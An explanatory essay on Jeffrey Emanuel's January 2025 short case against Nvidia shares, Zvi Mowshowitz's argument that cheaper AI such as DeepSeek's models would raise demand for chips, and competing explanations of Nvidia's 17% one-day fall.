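# Zvi Mowshowitz and Jeffrey Emanuel's short case for Nvidia

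## Emanuel's essay and the fall in Nvidia's shares, January 2025

Jeffrey Emanuel is a software developer who spent about ten years as an investment analyst at hedge funds, including Millennium and Balyasny. In January 2025 he published "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", a blog post of nearly 12,000 words arguing that shares in Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, were overpriced. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a blog that follows AI closely. When investors sold Nvidia shares heavily that month, he argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and he bought more shares.

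A short case is an argument that a share is overpriced, so that an investor could profit by betting on its fall. The investor usually does this through a short sale, which means borrowing shares, selling them at today's price and hoping to buy them back for less before returning them. Emanuel thought Nvidia's shares were overpriced even though he expected AI to change nearly every part of the economy within five to ten years and considered Nvidia's chips the fastest available.

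Nvidia's main products are graphics processing units (GPUs), which supply most of the compute, or processing power, that AI companies use to train and run models. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Anyone valuing Nvidia in early 2025 had to guess how much compute the world would buy and how much of the money spent on it Nvidia would keep.

### From DeepSeek's papers to the sell-off

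DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with reportedly fewer than 200 employees, published the technical paper for its general model, V3, on 26 December 2024. The paper put the training cost at $5.6 million, though people later disputed what that figure meant. According to Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, V3 at first looked much like earlier downloadable models from Meta and Mistral. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a rival to OpenAI's best reasoning model, o1. R1 was a version of V3 trained to reason through a problem before answering. Nvidia's shares still ended that week higher.

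Emanuel began writing the essay on the afternoon of Friday 24 January, after talking about Nvidia with a friend at a hedge fund, and finished early on Saturday, according to a MarketWatch profile reproduced in the forum post *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya shared the essay with his 1.8 million followers on X, and the investor Naval Ravikant shared it with his 2.6 million. Morgan Brown, a vice president at Dropbox, pointed to it in a thread that drew more than 13 million views. It also reached programmers through the discussion site Hacker News, under a milder title. In *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, Willison (2025) thought that even this title undersold the essay. DeepSeek was becoming famous over the same weekend, and its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store (Fortune, 2025).

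On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares opened about 12.5% down and closed down 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Other companies that had risen with AI also fell. By mid-afternoon the chip manufacturer TSMC was down more than 15% and the power company Vistra more than a quarter, according to McKenna's *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (2025). When Nvidia fell 14.01% on 20 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), Phillips's *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* (2026) compared the fall with that of January 2025, describing the session as the worst "since DeepSeek".

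### The bull case, and who keeps the profit

Emanuel starts with the reasons to own the shares. The largest technology companies had decided that they must not fall behind in AI, and Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the equipment they were buying. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was about 75% overall and, by his account, above 90% on its best data-centre chips. Makers of computer memory average around 20%, though that market has only three significant firms.

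For years, demand for those chips had rested on the observation that models improve predictably as developers train them with more data, more compute and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Emanuel saw two weaknesses in this. The first was that good text was running short. He estimated that the world's digitised books, papers and newspapers came to perhaps 7 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), while leading training sets already held nearly 15 trillion and included much of that material. The second was that it was unclear what developers would do with an expensive cluster of chips once training ended, since the next model would need newer ones.

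Nvidia bulls could point to inference-time scaling, which meant that demand for chips could keep growing through use of the models even if training hit a limit. A model like o1 writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies, and the more reasoning it generates, the likelier the reply is to be right. Emanuel found that o1-pro, the most expensive version, could take over five minutes on a prompt that an ordinary model would start answering within ten seconds. OpenAI had spent more than $3,000 of compute on some single tasks when testing its next model, o3.

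Emanuel accepted all of this but doubted that one company would keep most of the profit. He noted that the Wright brothers' aircraft business, in all its present-day forms, was worth less than $10 billion, and that Ford was worth about 1.1% as much as Nvidia. He traced Nvidia's margins to a few advantages. Its drivers, the software that lets a computer operate the chip, worked reliably. Engineers wrote their fastest code in CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, which made it hard to switch. Nvidia also owned the best interconnect, the high-speed links that let thousands of GPUs work on one job, because it had bought the Israeli firm Mellanox for $6.9 billion. Its profits paid for more research than rivals could afford. AMD's GPUs cost roughly half as much for the same raw calculating power, but large AI developers mostly passed them over.

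Interconnect is vital in training, but inference can run on a handful of GPUs. The shift towards inference that excited Nvidia's shareholders therefore moved demand towards work in which Nvidia had a smaller lead.

### The five threats

Two start-ups had found ways around the interconnect problem. Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, about 57 times the area of Nvidia's H100 and, by Emanuel's figures, some 32 times as fast on AI work. Data that would otherwise travel between dozens of GPUs stays on one chip. Groq builds chips only for inference, with perfectly predictable timing, so its engineers can tune the software far more tightly. Both companies were running Meta's open Llama models at more than 1,300 tokens a second, over ten times the speed of ChatGPT. Speed matters more when a reasoning model has to produce thousands of tokens before the user sees an answer.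 But Groq's servers cost $2 million to $3 million each and are cheap per request only if customers keep them busy. Emanuel claimed only that the two companies could take away some of the growth that investors expected of Nvidia over the next two or three years.

The custom chips of Nvidia's customers worried Emanuel more. Google was on the sixth generation of its design. Amazon was preparing a cluster of more than 400,000 of its chips for the AI company Anthropic, and Microsoft and OpenAI had announced plans of their own. These chips did not have to match Nvidia's to save their owners money. At a 90% gross margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $4,000 to make. A customer that spends $4,000 on a home-made chip half as fast gets five times as much computing for its money. The costs of design teams, electricity and software reduce that gain, but the margin leaves a lot of room for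 them. Emanuel told MarketWatch that this was the point that convinced him, because a handful of these customers supplied most of Nvidia's high-margin revenue.

Switching chips is of little use if the code runs only on CUDA. Programmers were increasingly writing in frameworks such as Triton, JAX and MLX, which translate one program into fast code for several makers' chips. Emanuel compared this to the 1980s, when the best-selling software was written by hand in assembly language, which is specific to one kind of processor, until compilers improved enough that hardly anyone bothered. He expected language models to speed up the move away from CUDA by porting its code directly to other chips, generally within a year or two. He also cited the hacker George Hotz, whose company was writing its own replacement for AMD's unreliable drivers.

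DeepSeek's efficiency takes up the longest part of the essay. Emanuel describes several savings that compound:

- DeepSeek stored many of the numbers used in training in 8 bits, which saves memory and so reduces the number of GPUs needed.
- It compressed the record of earlier text that a model consults as it writes, another heavy user of memory.
- V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.
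- The model can predict more than one token at a time, which by Emanuel's account roughly doubles the speed of inference.

Emanuel overstates some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains. He compares its 8-bit method with 32-bit training, when most large labs were already doing much of the work in 16 bits. He also suggests that two consumer graphics cards could hold the active part of V3. But different tokens use different parts of the model, so whoever runs it has to keep all of it in memory. Using only part of the model for each token reduces the computation, not the memory needed.

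Emanuel's headline number, a 45-fold gain in training efficiency, is weakly sourced. In the body of the essay he attributes it to "some measurements" and to figures circulating online, and says he is willing to believe they are roughly right. In the conclusion he drops this caution and states that DeepSeek matched its rivals at about 1/45th of the compute cost. The Felder Report, an investment newsletter, quoted that sentence. Emanuel had better evidence in DeepSeek's prices, since it charged about 95% less than OpenAI and Anthropic for access to its models. Even this evidence is indirect, because a low price can reflect a thin margin as well as a low cost.

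Emanuel's most important conclusion for the shares concerned demand for compute. On a naive view, he wrote, the efficiency gain meant that total demand should be divided by some large number, perhaps 25 or 30. He added that exponential growth would soon make up for a one-off division. If demand doubles every year, however, recovering from that division takes nearly five years, a long time for a share priced on the next few years of sales. The calculation also assumes that the amount of AI work stays fixed while its cost collapses, which is the assumption Mowshowitz would attack.

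The last item on the list is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories, and TSMC will make advanced chips for anyone who pays up front and guarantees enough volume. Emanuel thought a rich customer could hire away some of Nvidia's designers and have a competing chip in two or three years, made by the same process as Nvidia's own.

Emanuel concluded that at least one of five separate threats would probably hurt Nvidia's margins or growth. He did not assign them probabilities. If each had a 30% chance of succeeding and all were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But they are not independent, because TSMC's openness matters mainly in making custom chips possible, and custom chips are worth little to outside developers without software that frees them from CUDA. With the same 30% chances,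 the combined figure would therefore be lower, though one success would still be enough for his case.

### How a share can fall while sales rise

Nvidia's shares cost about 20 times the company's estimated sales for 2025. Investors pay that much only if they expect sales to multiply and margins to last, so the price can be too high even if the company does very well. Emanuel, who did not predict that Nvidia would shrink, asked what would happen if sales grew by 85% instead of more than 100%, and if the gross margin slipped from 75% to 70%, which would still be remarkable for a chip company.

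Suppose that Nvidia's sales last year were 100 at a 75% gross margin, and that investors expect sales to double at the same margin, for a gross profit of 150. In Emanuel's disappointing case, sales reach 185 and the margin is 70%, so gross profit is 129.5. That is 73% more than the year before but 14% less than investors expected. If they valued each dollar of gross profit as before, the shares would be worth 14% less. They would probably value it less, because the high multiple was based on expected growth and growth has slowed. If the multiple also fell by a quarter, the shares would lose 35% of their value despite the rise in profit.

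Emanuel told MarketWatch that a company that will earn exceptional returns for only a couple of years should not be priced at 30 times its earnings. The weak point of his argument is the essay's closing claim that the market had priced in none of these risks. MarketWatch found that 61 of 67 analysts rated the shares a buy and none a sell, which suggests a lopsided consensus. But analysts' ratings are a poor guide to what risks investors have priced in, and the essay gives no estimate of what the shares were worth.

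### Did the essay move the price?

Several people, including Emanuel himself, gave him part of the credit for Monday's fall. The next day, on the Bankless podcast episode *DeepSeek R1 & The Short Case For Nvidia Stock* (2025), he argued that his essay had contributed to it alongside the news about DeepSeek. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine noted that people online were describing the essay as "an important catalyst" and called it a candidate for the most impactful short research report ever. MarketWatch made the claim in its headline, *Blogger who helped spark Nvidia's $600 billion stock collapse* (2025), and Slashdot repeated it in *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*.

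The evidence that the essay contributed to the fall is mostly its readership and timing. Emanuel's analytics showed 35 people on the page on Saturday morning and 1,500 at once by that night, before the traffic crashed his site. The training cost of V3 had been public for a month without hurting the shares, so something new must have reached investors that weekend, and the essay was new. More of its readers were in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, than in any other city. Emanuel guessed that many were Nvidia employees and that he had persuaded some of them to sell shares they had held for years. The MarketWatch profile treats this as plausible but hard to prove. Many people in San Jose who don't work for Nvidia would also read a long essay on AI chips, and the readership figures don't show who sold shares.

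DeepSeek's app was new to most investors that weekend too. McKenna, reporting that day, blamed DeepSeek for the losses and did not mention Emanuel. The spread of the losses also suggests that DeepSeek was the cause. If investors had been acting on Emanuel's arguments about custom chips or CUDA, TSMC's shares should have held up, since it would manufacture the rival chips. Power companies' shares should have held up too, since a data centre needs electricity whoever designed its processors. Both fell, which fits a fear that the world would need less compute altogether. Emanuel's pages on DeepSeek may have spread that fear, but it could have spread without him.

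Emanuel told MarketWatch that he never held a short position in Nvidia and had written the essay out of intellectual curiosity. The essay ended with a note that hedge funds could hire him through two expert networks, and by the end of the week they were paying him $1,000 an hour to talk about Nvidia on the phone.

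## Mowshowitz on cheaper models and the demand for chips

Mowshowitz set out his view of demand in two blog posts. He published the first on Monday 27 January 2025, while Nvidia's shares were still falling, and the second, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, two days later. Neither post mentions Emanuel or his essay. Mowshowitz was disputing the view that DeepSeek's efficiency meant the world would need fewer chips. Emanuel had argued for that view at length, so the posts address only that part of his thesis.

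### What the $5.5 million paid for

In both posts Mowshowitz told readers to calm down about the cost of training V3. DeepSeek had counted 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) and priced them at $2 each, roughly the rental price. That comes to $5.576 million, which people rounded to $5.5 million or $5.6 million. The GPU-hours are equivalent to about 2,000 GPUs running for two months, and Understanding AI also says training took two months.

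DeepSeek did not rent the chips, however. It trained V3 on its own cluster of H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules, and its engineers had tuned the cluster's hardware and software to each other. Building that cluster cost far more than $5.5 million, and Mowshowitz pointed out that nobody could get R1 by spending only that amount. The figure also leaves out the engineers' pay, data collection, earlier experiments to find out what would work, and the compute used to turn V3 into R1.

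Outsiders could only guess at DeepSeek's total costs. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mowshowitz quoted, counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and estimated that DeepSeek cost $500 million a year to run, perhaps more than $1 billion. Mowshowitz thought hundreds of millions a year was plausible. He still found this remarkable, because he estimated that its American rivals were spending tens of billions.

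The 45-fold efficiency claim looks weaker given that the $5.5 million covers only a single training run. Emanuel compared it with the $100 million or more that leading American labs had spent on training one model. If those figures also cover only the final run, the comparison is fair, but $100 million divided by $5.576 million is about 18. For a factor of 45, the rival model would need to have cost $250 million. Annual budgets differ by a factor of 10 to 20, based on Lambert's estimate for DeepSeek and the roughly $10 billion he attributed to large American companies, but those companies spend the money on much more than training one language model.

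Part of DeepSeek's saving may also have come from following another lab. Mowshowitz cited a report by the newsletter ChinaTalk that a follower needs about a tenth of the compute the leading lab needs, and he thought this was at least directionally right. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1. Frontier labs can copy DeepSeek's engineering, but they can't get this part of the saving because they have no leader to follow.

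Emanuel's division by 25 or 30 was meant to cover inference as well as training, but none of these numbers measures the cost of inference. The evidence for inference is DeepSeek's prices. A 95% discount is a 20-fold difference, and Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* (2025) repeats a report in the Economist that DeepSeek's price for using V3 would be less than a tenth of Anthropic's. So 30 is probably too high. But even a factor of 10 would be serious for Nvidia if demand for AI stayed the same.

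### How much memory V3 needs

V3 is a mixture of experts, the design described in NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, so it uses only a few of its parameters for each token but needs memory for all of them. Emanuel greatly understated how much memory that takes when he suggested that two consumer graphics cards would be enough.

At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the whole V3 model takes up about 671 gigabytes. The two cards Emanuel had in mind have 48 gigabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding V3 takes at least nine H100s, not counting any memory for the text that users send it. At $25,000 each, a price in Mowshowitz's second post, nine H100s cost $225,000, whereas Emanuel had suggested less than $2,000.

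The correction supports Mowshowitz's argument. Someone he quoted had objected that if a model became efficient enough to run on everyone's laptop, it was unclear why anyone would need more GPUs. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek was nowhere near that point, and that people would want powerful hardware for the best results even if a lot of other AI ran locally. Smaller models trained on R1's answers do fit on a laptop, but they are weaker. Mowshowitz also reported an estimate that using every personal computer in the world for AI would add only about 10% to the available compute, since most compute is in data centres.

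The size of V3 also weakens Emanuel's argument that interconnect matters much less in inference than in training. A model spread over nine or more GPUs has to pass data between them for every token. NVIDIA now advertises a system of 72 linked GPUs for this kind of model and says R1 and others run ten times as fast on it. That figure is NVIDIA's own, but the engineering reason for linking the chips is sound.

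The same facts are less favorable to Nvidia on price, because an H100 is an expensive choice for a customer who needs memory. In a comparison that Mowshowitz quoted, the H100 cost about $312 per gigabyte of memory, AMD's MI300X $104 and Apple's M2 Ultra $26, but Apple's memory is much slower, which limits how many users one machine can serve. Mowshowitz called the comparison "cute" and then discussed why Apple's shares had risen.

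### Why Mowshowitz expected demand to rise

Mowshowitz's main claim was that cheaper and better open models would, on balance, increase demand for Nvidia's GPUs. He wrote that if he were Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, he would want as many GPUs as he could get, even more so than before DeepSeek's release, because every improvement in method makes each chip more productive. A lab that learns to train V3 for $5.5 million can go on to train better models.

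Mowshowitz advised Meta's engineers to ask what would happen if they trained a model the way DeepSeek did, but with $5.5 billion of compute instead of $5.5 million. He quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI, who made the general point that a better algorithm gets more performance from a given amount of compute, while scaling adds compute, and a lab can do both. Mowshowitz added that there were now several things to scale. A lab could make the underlying model more intelligent, have it reason for longer, or teach it to use its reasoning better.

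Several of the people Mowshowitz quoted in support worked for OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that compute was more important than ever. OpenAI was trying to raise enormous sums for data centres at the time, so it had a strong incentive to say so. DeepSeek provided better evidence. Its chief executive had said in November that the company's main constraint was access to chips, and Mowshowitz pointed out that when DeepSeek became famous, it asked for support for computing infrastructure. If the most efficient lab in the world was short of chips, efficiency had evidently not removed the need for them.

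Inference was the other source of demand. Mowshowitz wrote that if the best models were going to be this cheap to run, their uses would multiply. Even if nothing better than R1 appeared for ten years, he thought, the world would still buy a great many Nvidia chips to run it. Within days of the app's success, DeepSeek's free service had slowed down badly. DeepSeek blamed a malicious attack, while Mowshowitz thought the cause might be too many users. Either way, the slowdown is weak evidence of demand for chips, because heavy use of a free app doesn't show that anyone will pay for the chips needed to run it.

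He also argued that Nvidia could have sold every chip it made either way, "given the way it has decided to set prices". Nvidia charged less than its customers would have paid, so they wanted more chips than it could supply. If Nvidia can make 100 chips and customers want 150 at the current price, demand can fall by a third before Nvidia sells fewer chips. This excess demand protects the company against a moderate fall, but not against the thirtyfold fall Emanuel described, which would leave demand for only 5 chips. With supply already short, a rise in demand also does little for sales until TSMC can make more chips, unless Nvidia raises its prices.

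Mowshowitz said he would change his mind and expect cheaper AI to reduce the demand for chips if AI were close to a limit on how good it could become, so that more compute hardly improved it and people had a fixed set of uses for it. Greater efficiency would then mostly reduce what people spent on AI. He thought that anyone who believed this had not understood what existing models could do, let alone what a human-level AI would do.

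Emanuel also expected AI to transform the economy, but he still thought the demand for compute might fall for a time. Demand can lag even when AI is capable, because companies need time to rebuild their work around a new tool and someone has to check what it produces. The two men therefore disagreed about how much more AI people would buy when the price fell, and how soon.

### The Jevons effect in numbers

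Economists call the outcome Mowshowitz expected the "Jevons paradox". In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines got more work out of each tonne of coal, and that Britain burned more coal as a result, because steam power became worth using for more purposes. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the paradox during the sell-off, and Mowshowitz quoted him, remarking that it is not really a paradox.

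The Kent Clark Center explains that greater efficiency has this effect only if the saving lowers the price and demand is highly responsive to price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose that the compute needed for a task, and with it the price, falls by a factor *k*, and that the elasticity is a constant *e*. People then buy *k*^*e* times as many tasks. Each task uses 1/*k* as much compute as before, so total compute changes by a factor of

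*k*^*e* × 1/*k* = *k*^(*e* − 1)

The table shows the results of a 30-fold fall in cost, all relative to levels before the fall. The last column gives the time compute takes to return to its old level, assuming that demand would have doubled every year anyway.

| Elasticity | Tasks bought | Total compute | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
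| 1.3 | 83 | 2.8 | 0 |

The first row, Emanuel's division by 30, assumes that people would buy no more AI at one-thirtieth of the price. That is very unlikely, and some of his own evidence counts against it. Few customers would pay the $3,000 that OpenAI spent on single tasks when testing o3, but a 30-fold price cut would reduce that to $100, and many legal or engineering questions are worth $100 to answer.

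Mowshowitz's argument needs an elasticity above one, not just above zero, and he gave no estimate. At 0.5, people buy more than five times as much AI, but the demand for compute still falls by 82%. The Kent Clark Center doubts that demand for AI will respond strongly enough, but it gives no estimate either. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) argues more cautiously from Jevons that nobody should presume efficiency will reduce the demand for GPUs, and the arithmetic supports this weaker claim without any data.

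If the elasticity of demand is above one, a bigger efficiency gain is better for Nvidia. The 45-fold gain that Emanuel presented as bad for the company would then help it more than a 10-fold gain. The dispute over DeepSeek's true costs affects the size of the change in demand but not its direction.

In the formula, compute is the whole cost of a task, which favors Mowshowitz's argument. If half the cost is instead the time of a person who checks the result, a 30-fold fall in the cost of compute makes the task only about 48% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, people would then buy about 2.4 times as many tasks, and total compute would fall to 8% of its old level. The person who raised the question of laptops similarly doubted that demand would soar until AI agents could work without a human supervising each one. Mowshowitz responded about laptops but said little about supervision.

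The formula also assumes that people keep wanting the same quality of answer, which understates Mowshowitz's case. As Fortune (2025) pointed out, reasoning models such as R1 give better answers when they use more computing power. If a model needs a thirtieth of the compute but users let it reason ten times as long, each task needs a third of the old compute. Even if users ran no extra tasks in response, total demand for compute would fall by two-thirds instead of 97%, and demand that doubled every year would return to its old level in about 19 months.

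Timing also matters because demand responds slowly to lower prices. Coal consumption grew over decades as manufacturers and railways found new uses for steam. If the elasticity were 0.5 in the first year and 1.3 after ten, Mowshowitz would eventually be right that cheaper models increase demand for chips, but Nvidia's shareholders would have some very bad years first.

Emanuel had anticipated part of this when he conceded that exponential growth might make up for a one-off fall in demand, for instance if large numbers of humanoid robots needed constant inference. But he argued that Nvidia's share price already assumed a great deal of growth.

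This is a good reply, because growth already included in Nvidia's share price cannot also make up for a loss. But it does not address the Jevons effect, in which cheaper models create demand that nobody had counted on. Emanuel kept to his original argument in an interview the day after the sell-off. According to Bankless, he argued that the industry might have been relying too heavily on compute-intensive methods and that its hardware needs could soon be very different. The published summary of the interview contains no reply to Nadella's point.

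### Where they agreed, and what Mowshowitz left out

Emanuel and Mowshowitz agreed on most of the facts about DeepSeek. Emanuel thought its models were as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz called R1 by far the best model at its price and used it for a large share of his own questions, though he thought DeepSeek had cut some corners that mattered to customers. Both thought the company was probably telling the truth about the training run. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had claimed on television that DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 H100s. Mowshowitz noted that Wang offered no evidence, but also that DeepSeek had a strong motive to lie.

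Mowshowitz and Emanuel both expected rivals to copy DeepSeek's methods quickly, but they drew opposite conclusions. Emanuel thought copying would spread the savings through the industry and reduce everyone's need for chips, while Mowshowitz thought it meant that labs with far more chips than DeepSeek would soon use them far more efficiently.

Mowshowitz and Emanuel disagreed in the same way about Meta, which DeepSeek had embarrassed. Both repeated an anonymous claim that more than a dozen people in Meta's AI group each earned more than V3 had cost to train, although Mowshowitz warned that this put too much weight on the $5.5 million training figure. Emanuel asked how Mark Zuckerberg could keep spending billions on 100,000 H100s when DeepSeek had built a better model with about 2,000 GPUs. Mowshowitz thought Meta should panic and then apply DeepSeek's methods with a thousand times the budget.

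Emanuel described five threats to Nvidia, and Mowshowitz's two posts barely touch on any except efficiency. He did not discuss whether Google's and Amazon's own chips would take business from Nvidia, whether programmers would move away from CUDA, or how long a gross margin of 75% could last. Several of the big technology companies that he said would want as many GPUs as they could get were designing their own chips to replace them.

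Fortune observed that Nvidia's revenue could keep rising while its market share fell, if the market grew fast enough. For example, if spending on AI chips doubled and Nvidia's share of it dropped from 90% to 60%, its revenue would rise by a third. But if competition also pushed its gross margin down from 75% to 56%, its gross profit would be about the same as before. Mowshowitz could therefore be entirely right about the demand for compute and Nvidia's gross profit might still not grow.

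## Whether the fall in the share price made sense

If Mowshowitz was right about demand, the investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January made a mistake. The timing made him trust their judgment even less, because V3 and R1 were old news by then.

### The week's delay

The efficient market hypothesis holds that share prices already reflect all available information. On this view, a price moves only when people learn something new, and it moves at once, because anyone who notices that a share is mispriced can profit by trading before others catch up. The cost of V3 should therefore have affected Nvidia's shares in December, if at all, and Monday's fall should reflect only what people learned after Friday's close.

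Few of the facts about DeepSeek were very new. One exception was that its app reached the top of Apple's App Store on Sunday 26 January, according to Yuxi Liu's blog post *What crash?* (2025). Emanuel's essay was also new, but it analysed facts that were already public. The newsletter Every suggests that R1 went unnoticed at first because DeepSeek released it on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and that most of the American press caught up only after a New York Times article three days later. This explains some of the delay, but the article came out on a Thursday, so investors had all of Friday to trade on it.

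Mowshowitz thought investors had ignored V3 and R1, then panicked about an app. He considered the defence that the app's success was the news, since nobody could be sure until that weekend that DeepSeek would win the public's attention. That would explain the timing, but not why Nvidia lost the most. A popular free chatbot threatens OpenAI, but it has little effect on demand for chips, except to add to it, because someone has to buy chips to serve the new users.

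Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares January 2025 with July 2026, when the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, another model close to the best American ones. Prices moved almost immediately the second time. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, and those of the rival Chinese lab Zhipu fell 35.1%. K3 was not especially cheap, which may be why chip shares fell less than in 2025. Taboga warns that other major news came out in both periods, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either model. But the faster reaction suggests that the delay in 2025 came from inattention, and that investors had since learned to watch Chinese releases.

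### Mood and forced selling

On the Monday itself, Mowshowitz blamed the fall on "the vibes". He thought investors had held Nvidia for its strong earnings and good growth prospects, and because the mood was favourable, with a rising price attracting buyers afraid of missing out. They also held it because they had some idea of what human-level or smarter AI would mean, though in his view not nearly enough. He had long believed that the mood was inflating the price, partly for bad reasons, but that the shares were still cheap because investors underrated advanced AI so badly. He thought DeepSeek had mainly damaged the mood.

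He added that many people held Nvidia with borrowed money and that a large fall forces them to sell. Suppose an investor owns $200 of shares, half of it bought with a loan, and the lender requires the loan to stay at no more than half the shares' value. A 17% fall leaves $166 of shares against a debt of $100, so the investor has to sell $34 of them, which pushes the price down further. Forced selling is more likely to deepen a fall than to start one, and Nvidia had already lost most of the 17% when the market opened, so it probably explains more of what followed than of the initial drop.

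Technology shares moved in different directions, which suggests that mood was not the only cause of the fall. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that Apple rose 3.3% and Meta 1.9%. Constellation Energy, which had risen with AI, lost 20.8%, but the utilities Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power all gained. One analyst told Fortune (2025) that he had never seen such a gap between the panic in chip shares and the milder selling in the rest of technology. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, finds that around the release, American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure, and links this to the lower cost of adopting AI.

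Investors were evidently distinguishing, fairly consistently, between companies that supply compute and companies that use AI. Their fear for the demand for compute may have been mistaken, but it was more reasoned than the word "vibes" suggests. Mowshowitz had better evidence for "vibes" in Bitcoin's 5.4% fall over 24 hours, since DeepSeek had no obvious connection with cryptocurrency. He took the fall to mean that people were trading Bitcoin as if it were a technology share.

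Mowshowitz accepted that some decline in American technology shares was reasonable, since stronger Chinese competition is bad for many of these companies. He didn't think it was crazy to conclude that America was in more trouble than it had seemed and sell the whole sector. He expected the news to hurt OpenAI, which wasn't publicly traded. He thought it could also hurt Meta, which had wanted to lead in open models, but Meta's shares rose.

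Mowshowitz believed that DeepSeek had increased existential risk, the danger that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, by aiming to build human-level AI and give it away. But he told readers not to treat share prices as evidence about this risk in either direction, unless the catastrophe was only weeks away. One reason to agree is that investors could not collect on a bet that everyone will die.

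In the same post he disclosed that he had bought more Nvidia shares that day and would stay invested, so he had a financial stake in his diagnosis being right.

### A 17% move in the wrong direction

Two days later, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, Mowshowitz reported that people he knew who understood AI were saying Nvidia's shares should have gone up, so the 17% fall was in the wrong direction. He argued that the shares would presumably also have fallen on the opposite news, that AI was "hitting a wall", and reminded readers of the reaction to such reports some months before.

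The test relies on a sound principle, that a share's price today should be the average of what it would be worth under each possible outcome, weighted by likelihood. If only two outcomes are possible and the share would be worth less than today's price under one, it must be worth more under the other.

Besides becoming cheap or stalling, AI might keep improving while needing ever more chips, which could be the best outcome for Nvidia. Suppose the shares would be worth $150 in that case, $80 if AI becomes cheap and $50 if it stalls, and that investors put the chances at 60%, 20% and 20%. The price is then $116. If news raises the chance of cheap AI to 50% and the other chances shrink in proportion, the price drops to $102.50. If the chance of a stall rises to 50% instead, the price drops to $91.25.

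An investor with these estimates could sell on either piece of news without being inconsistent. Mowshowitz's test reveals an inconsistency only in people who already agree that cheap AI is better for Nvidia than expensive AI, so it depends on the Jevons effect and adds no independent support for it.

Mowshowitz quoted a remark by Daniel Eth that is harder to dismiss. Eth thought that chip shares would have risen if newspapers had presented DeepSeek as proof that AI progress was not stalling, instead of as proof that AI needs fewer chips. Both descriptions fit the same model. Liu complained that nearly every professional quoted in the press assumed a fixed amount of AI work. The only exception Liu made was for Morgan Stanley, which expected lower costs to increase use. Liu had bought more Nvidia and TSMC shares after R1 came out, was shocked by the fall, and gave up on the efficient market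 hypothesis. Liu suspected that many sellers were noise traders, the economist Fischer Black's term for people who trade on noise as though it were information. But analysts' comments to reporters after a fall are weak evidence of why other people sold.

In the Daring Fireball blog post *CNBC* (2025), John Gruber judged that the market was "reacting pretty sensibly", because DeepSeek had overturned several assumptions about AI. Hansen and Alpert report that the research firm Morningstar kept its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share because demand for GPUs still exceeded supply. Nvidia closed at about $143 on Friday and about $118 on Monday. By Morningstar's estimate, the price moved in the right direction but too far, from roughly 10% too high to 9% too low.

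### The tariff theory

Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, and Lee could not see why investors would need a week to react to R1. Late on Monday, Trump threatened tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's. Lee suspected that someone had tipped off traders about the tariffs. He admitted that he couldn't prove it, but noted that the shares did not fall again after the announcement, as if the price already reflected it.

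Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, took the suspicion further. Many people had told him that the fall made no sense as a response to DeepSeek and that they were buying. He wrote that if insiders with political connections had sold them the shares, those insiders had cheated them. He also wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, had no reason to exist if it couldn't find out who was responsible.

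Mowshowitz was fairly confident that the tariff threat didn't explain the fall. Trump had already talked about such tariffs on Joe Rogan's podcast, so investors partly knew of the threat. Mowshowitz also didn't think that a mere threat, which was probably a bluff, could justify a 17% fall in Nvidia's share price. He saw the next day's recovery as further evidence against the theory. But he conceded that Trump was capable of warning friends at hedge funds, and said he would consider this the next time he was about to buy in a hurry.

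The lack of a second fall fits Lee's theory, but it fits Mowshowitz's equally well, since investors who thought Trump was bluffing would have done nothing. Tuesday's recovery doesn't settle the matter either, because insiders who had sold Nvidia short would have bought the shares back once the threat was public, which would have raised the price.

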